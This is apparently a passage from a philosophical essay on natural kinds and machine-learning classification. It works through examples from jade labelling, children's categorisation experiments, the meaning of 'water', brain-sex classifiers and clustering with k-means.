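A third possible label is "jade according to a laboratory". In these two markets it agrees with "sold as jade" for every stone, but the two labels differ where dealers sell imitations. *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* describes 2012 tests of seven pieces bought in Guangzhou as nephrite. Three were genuine and four were glass. In a market like that, appearance would still predict what dealers sell as jade, but it would predict the laboratory's result poorly.

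A density reading would help predict the laboratory's label, because the glass had a specific gravity of 2.53 and the nephrite 2.95. But a single cutoff would not be enough if the market also sold a denser imitation. The classifier would then need a range for each mineral and would have to reject stones outside both. Invariance allows this because it requires a stable link between the features and the label, which a category with two hidden causes can have.

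### What people sort by

The labels in a training set usually come from people, and psychologists have tested whether people's categories follow a hidden cause. Frank Keil reported some of the best-known experiments in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989). In one of the stories he told children, doctors dyed a raccoon black, gave it a white stripe and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it, so that it looked and smelled like a skunk. Most kindergarten children said it was now a skunk. Most fourth-graders, who are nine or ten, said it was still a raccoon.

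The older children didn't treat manufactured objects this way. In one story, someone turned a coffee pot into a bird feeder, and children of all ages agreed that it was now a bird feeder. The youngest children didn't go by looks alone either, since they mostly denied that anyone could turn a porcupine into a cactus. By about ten, children seem to think that something other than appearance makes an animal what it is, but that a manufactured object is whatever it is now used as. We can't tell from the stories what children think this deeper property is, and most of them probably couldn't have said.

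In *Water Is Not H₂O* (1994), the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people to estimate how much H₂O various liquids contain, including some that we call water and some that we don't. The average estimate was about 91 per cent for tea and about 69 per cent for swamp water. Since we call only the second liquid water, people's beliefs about this hidden structure can't alone explain which liquids they call water. Malt found that a liquid's source, location and use also mattered.

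These figures are beliefs, but measurements of real liquids show the same pattern. A cup of black tea is more than 99 per cent water by weight, compared with about 96.5 per cent for seawater.

The philosopher Robin Hendry suggests in reply that "water" applies to things that are mostly H₂O and don't belong to some more salient category. Tea is mostly H₂O, but we have a more informative word for it. This explains Malt's result without giving up the link to composition. But it also makes the use of "water" depend on people's interests again, since "tea" is more salient because people want to drink it.

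A classifier trained to predict which liquids people call water would do badly if its only input were H₂O content. It would also need information about where the liquid came from and what people do with it. A chemist would treat those as surface cues, but they help determine whether people call a liquid water.

### Whether a successful classifier has found a kind

If a classifier can separate two groups, the difference between them is not necessarily a real division in nature. Neuroscientists have debated this point about male and female brains. According to an article from the University of Melbourne, algorithms can predict a person's sex from a brain scan with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, and some researchers conclude that the algorithms must be detecting an underlying difference. *Because the machine can discriminate*, a study of this research, describes how machine learning offered believers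 in two distinct types of brain a "truly categorical" method.

The neuroscientist Daphna Joel thinks that the categories would be justified only if knowing that somebody had a "female" or "male" brain let us predict other things about that brain. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a scan gives 20 independent measurements, each normally distributed, and on each one the male and female averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations (again with invented numbers). Any single measurement predicts sex correctly only 58 per cent of the time. Adding up all 20 gives an accuracy of

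$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4\sqrt{20}}{2}\right) \approx 0.81,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the two sexes are equally common.

Yet these brains don't fall into two clumps. Even on the combined score, the male and female averages are only 1.8 standard deviations apart, and two equally large normal groups must be more than 2 apart for their pooled scores to show two peaks. Sex explains only about 4 per cent of the variation in any one measurement. Real brain measurements aren't independent, so the exact figures would differ, but a classifier can still be accurate by combining many small differences.

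Real classifiers have accuracies in this range. *Not so binary or generalizable* (Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues, 2025), a letter about a widely publicized study, points out that the study's method misclassified 18 per cent of participants from outside the original sample, which matched the average performance over the previous 12 years. But the argument doesn't depend on these errors. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to tell which hospital an X-ray came from was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and that doesn't mean the two hospitals' patients have different kinds of lung.

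Ward (2026), in *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, argues that we should not conflate supervised classification with scientific classification. Supervised training starts from labelled examples and doesn't address whether the labels divide the subject correctly. Ward relies on cluster theories of natural kinds. In one influential version, the members of a kind share many properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. Ward concludes that male and female brains are not natural kinds, and attributes the dispute over them mainly to conflicting assumptions about what would count as two brain types, rather than to conflicting data.

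That conclusion is compatible with real average differences between the sexes, and the classifier can still be useful. Someone who only wants to predict a person's sex from a scan can judge the classifier by its accuracy, just as a dealer who only wants to know what sells as jade can ignore the chemistry.

### Clustering without labels

Ward is more hopeful about some unsupervised methods, which look for groups in unlabeled data, if researchers use them cautiously. When researchers applied clustering algorithms to 2,176 brains, the common types of brain were similarly common in females and males. This is better evidence about brain types than a supervised classifier's accuracy, because the algorithms could have found two groups that matched the sexes but did not.

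Philosophers disagree about how much clustering can establish. *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) recounts an exchange from the year before. David Watson claimed that people come to recognize natural kinds by using clustering algorithms or some very similar process. Tom Sterkenburg replied that someone must first choose how to measure the distance between two examples, and that this choice, more than the algorithm, determines which kinds are identified.

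Four stones are enough to show what Sterkenburg means. Take one white and one green stone of each mineral. Score greenness as 0 or 1, and let the specific gravity be 2.95 for nephrite and 3.33 for jadeite. The k-means algorithm divides examples into a chosen number of groups, $k$, so that the squared distances from each example to the centre of its group add up to as little as possible. With $k = 2$, it compares these two divisions:

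| | Total squared distance, specific gravity | Total squared distance, density in kg/m³ |
|---|---|---|
| White stones and green stones | 0.14 | 144,400 |
| Nephrite and jadeite | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm sorts the stones by colour when density is expressed as specific gravity, but by mineral when it is expressed in kilograms per cubic metre. Rescaling both features so that they vary equally is a common remedy, but here it produces an exact tie. Setting $k$ to 4 would give every stone its own group, and the calculation gives no reason to choose 2 instead.

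Sterkenburg's second objection is that clustering has no clear standard of success. He cites a mathematical proof that no clustering algorithm can be ideal. Watson answers that the choice of distance is part of the algorithm, and that if we exclude such choices, supervised methods don't count as algorithms either. He also says we can test clusters for stability, for example by drawing new samples from the data and checking whether the same groups reappear.

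Testing for stability can eliminate groups that arose by chance, but it doesn't settle which distance to use. In a large collection with clearly white and clearly green stones, the colour groups could reappear in every sample when the algorithm expresses density as specific gravity, and the mineral groups could do so when it uses kilograms per cubic metre. Watson, whose view here is close to Putnam's, can accept this because he holds that each clustering may be "the right answer to a different question".

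Mollema argues that Sterkenburg's objection is too severe, because clustering can help scientists approximate natural kinds even if no algorithm is ideal. But he also thinks Watson is too quick to compare scientific classification with everyday thought and language. People did not arrive at the ordinary use of the word "water" by grouping samples by their H₂O content, which fits Malt's results.

### Boundaries that support more predictions

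A realist about kinds can accept that our interests determine which questions we ask and still hold that some boundaries are better than others. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) described natural kinds as classes that we regard as having explanatory importance, whose usual features are held together or explained by "deep-lying mechanisms". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists support for inductive inferences among the usual criteria for a natural kind. All samples of zinc share many properties besides being zinc, whereas a group consisting of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar supports no useful predictions.

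By this standard, "jadeite" is a more useful category than "jade" in a chemistry laboratory. A chemist who knows that a stone is jadeite can predict its main elements and, within a small range, its specific gravity, but one who knows only that it is jade has to consider two possible compositions. "Jade" still supports predictions about toughness and polish, and a carver who has learned to work one of the minerals can apply much of that skill to the other. "Sold as jade" supports predictions about trade, but very few about geology where dealers sell glass as jade.

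This makes naturalness a matter of degree, as LaPorte also thinks. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, another review of his book, doubts that anyone can measure the degrees. "Reinforced concrete beam" helps explain how many buildings stand up, but it would be odd to call it a natural kind. The name of a specialized hormone blocker explains far less but seems much more natural. Counting explanations therefore doesn't reproduce our judgements about what is natural.

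According to John Dupré's "promiscuous realism", there can be many correct ways to classify the same things. A florist counts calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, while a botanist doesn't because they fall outside the genus *Lilium*, and Dupré thinks neither is wrong. *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about 'natural kinds'* goes further by proposing to drop the word "natural" and study kinds together with the human aims behind them.

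The doubts about measurement are serious for a single ranking of all categories, which developers rarely need. They can often compare two boundaries on a definite set of predictions by withholding some features during training and then checking how well each category predicts them. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of jadeite and nephrite stones, and specific gravity has a standard deviation of 0.05 within each mineral. If someone sorts the stones by chemical analysis alone and then measures their specific gravity, the mineral explains about 94 per cent of the variation. In the invented brain data, where a classifier could be right 81 per cent of the time, sex explained about 4 per cent of the variation in each measurement.
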